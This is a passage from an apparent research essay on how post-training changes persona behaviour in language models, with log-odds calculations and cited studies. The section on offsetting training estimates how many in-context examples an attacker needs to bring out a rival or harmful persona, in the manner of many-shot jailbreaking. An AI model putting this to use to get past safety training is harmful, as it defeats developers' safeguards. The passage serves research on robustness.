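Suppose the untrained model acts as the target in 1% of cases with the opposing prompt, 5% with no prompt and 80% with the supporting one. After training, it does so in 90% of cases with no prompt, so training has added 5.1 to the log odds. If training has no other effect, the same shift predicts 63% with the opposing prompt and 99.8% with the supporting one. A result of 85% with the opposing prompt would mean that training also made the model give less weight to opposing text, while 30% would mean it gives that text more.

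The supporting prompt is less informative here because telling 99.8% from 99.5% would take thousands of runs. Weaker prompts that keep scores between about 10% and 90% make the comparison easier.

*Point of Order* covers four of the six combinations. The full prompt raised the untrained models' fool rate from 8% to 29%, and training without a prompt had the same effect. Adding the two effects in log odds predicts a rate of 66% for training and prompt together, and the observed rate was 57%. Without the numerical profile, the predicted rate is 69% and the observed rate was 80%. The effects therefore roughly add in log odds, although the fool rate isn't quite the same as the probability of a character.

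In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing supporting and opposing prompts. They used seven pairs of models with 7 to 9 billion weights, each pair consisting of a base model and its trained version. They changed one of 57 attributes in a persona prompt, such as from low to high risk tolerance, and measured how much the log odds of an answer moved. Depending on the model, the average effect after training was between 0.76 and 4.96 times as large as before training. The effect would have stayed the same if training had only shifted the starting point.

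The change was uneven, which suggests that training did more than make every answer more confident. In OLMo 3, the first stage of post-training strengthened the effect in 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and task, but the effect of gender shrank in all three kinds of task. Allowing for such differences gave a small but statistically significant improvement in predictions on new questions in OLMo 3 and Qwen 2.5. The models received general post-training, not training for one character, so the experiment tests how training changes the effect of context but not how firmly a trained character resists it.

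### How many examples offset a given amount of training

We can also measure the strength of training by the number of examples needed to overcome it. In the earlier illustration of Bigelow and colleagues' equation, $N$ examples of a rival persona added $0.6N^{0.6}$ to its log odds, so a rival that started at a probability of 1% reached even odds after about 30 examples.

Now suppose that training lowers the rival's starting probability to 0.01%. The log odds fall from −4.6 to −9.2, and the number of examples becomes

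$$N = \left(\frac{9.2}{0.6}\right)^{1/0.6} \approx 95$$

If training makes the rival character a hundred times less likely at the start, an attacker needs only 65 more examples to bring it out. At 30 to 40 tokens each, that is about 2,000 to 2,600 tokens, a small part of a modern context. To withstand 10,000 examples, the model would need training that lowers the rival's starting probability to about one in $10^{65}$. If training only makes rivals less likely at the start, a patient user with a long context will nearly always succeed in bringing one out.

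The values of 0.6 in this calculation are illustrative, and real values differ between personas and models. Bigelow and colleagues didn't train their models further, so applying the equation to training goes beyond their experiments. The calculation assumes that training changes only the starting probability, not the effect of each example.

That last assumption matters a great deal. If training leaves the rival at 1% but halves the evidence from each example, so that $N$ examples add $0.3N^{0.6}$, the rival again reaches even odds at about 95 examples. Halving the evidence delays that point as much as doubling the distance the evidence has to cover.

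| Examples | No training | Rival starts at 0.01% | Evidence halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.01% | 1% |
| 30 | 51% | 1% | 9% |
| 95 | 99% | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | over 99% | 99% | 93% |

Finding the number of examples that displaces a character therefore doesn't show how training protects it. For that, we need the whole curve.

### Does training only choose a default?

Training may only make one character the default, leaving the others as available as before given enough context, or it may build something that context can't supply.

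The best evidence that training sets only a default comes from *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024). They fitted an equation with separate terms for how likely a behaviour is at the start and how readily examples bring it out. In Llama 3.1 8B, post-training had lowered the starting probability of harmful behaviour but not how well the model learned it from examples. The figure of 95 is based on the assumption that post-training works this way.

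The way Maiya and colleagues produced their training data also suggests that training makes a character the default rather than teaching a new ability. Every in-character answer came from a model with the constitution in its prompt, so some model could already produce the character from context. However, the first teacher was much larger than the models it taught. For Llama and Qwen, the trained characters were also far more coherent than the prompted ones, so these small models may have gained an ability that the constitution alone couldn't give them. Gemma gained little from training compared with prompting, which better fits the idea that training only changed its default.

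Other results suggest that training can do more than shift a model's starting point. Arora and colleagues also trained small models on artificial text from five sources, then trained them further on only one. A little further training mostly changed which source the models expected, but heavier training also changed what they knew about the sources. Li and colleagues made unwanted personas hard to bring out even with prompts written to request them, though they didn't try prompts with dozens of examples. The uneven changes that Zhou and colleagues found are hard to explain if training only shifts a starting point. So is the effect of layers on unsafe advice, since choosing a default shouldn't depend much on where in the network the choice is stored.

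According to *PerMix-RLVR* (2026), models trained by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as maths problems, were much less sensitive to persona prompts than models trained to imitate example answers. They also became worse at playing personas when asked. This looks more like a reduced weight on context than a stronger preference for one character, and it affects personas that users want as well as those that developers want to prevent.

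The meeting transcripts are the clearest case of training that adds information. Averaged over the three models and three sets of meetings, no prompt brought the untrained models above a fool rate of 0.32, while the trained models reached 0.80, or 0.89 with labels for each remark's function. The gap is unsurprising, because the transcripts contain 1.72 million words and the prompts contained only a short summary of each person. Similarly, in the earlier measurements of task complexity, some of what post-training supplied would have taken millions of bits to add to the pretrained model.

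But information that a short prompt lacks may still fit in a long one. *Point of Order* limited the conversation history to 1,024 tokens, and nobody gave the untrained models a few hundred pages of a councillor's remarks. So for a character the model already knows, training probably does little more than set the default. For a private person, it stores information that would otherwise take up a lot of context. Some training also changes how strongly the model responds to context, and this may matter more for keeping the model in character.

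A direct test would put the training data into the context. Maiya and colleagues' 14 million tokens won't fit, but several hundred of the in-character answers will. The untrained model would get 0, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 of them. It would then be compared with the trained model on new situations, first with no other text and then with growing numbers of examples of a rival character. If the untrained model catches up on the new situations but adopts the rival character after far fewer examples, training has added resistance rather than knowledge of the character. If it never catches up, even with 1,000 answers, training has built something that this context can't supply.
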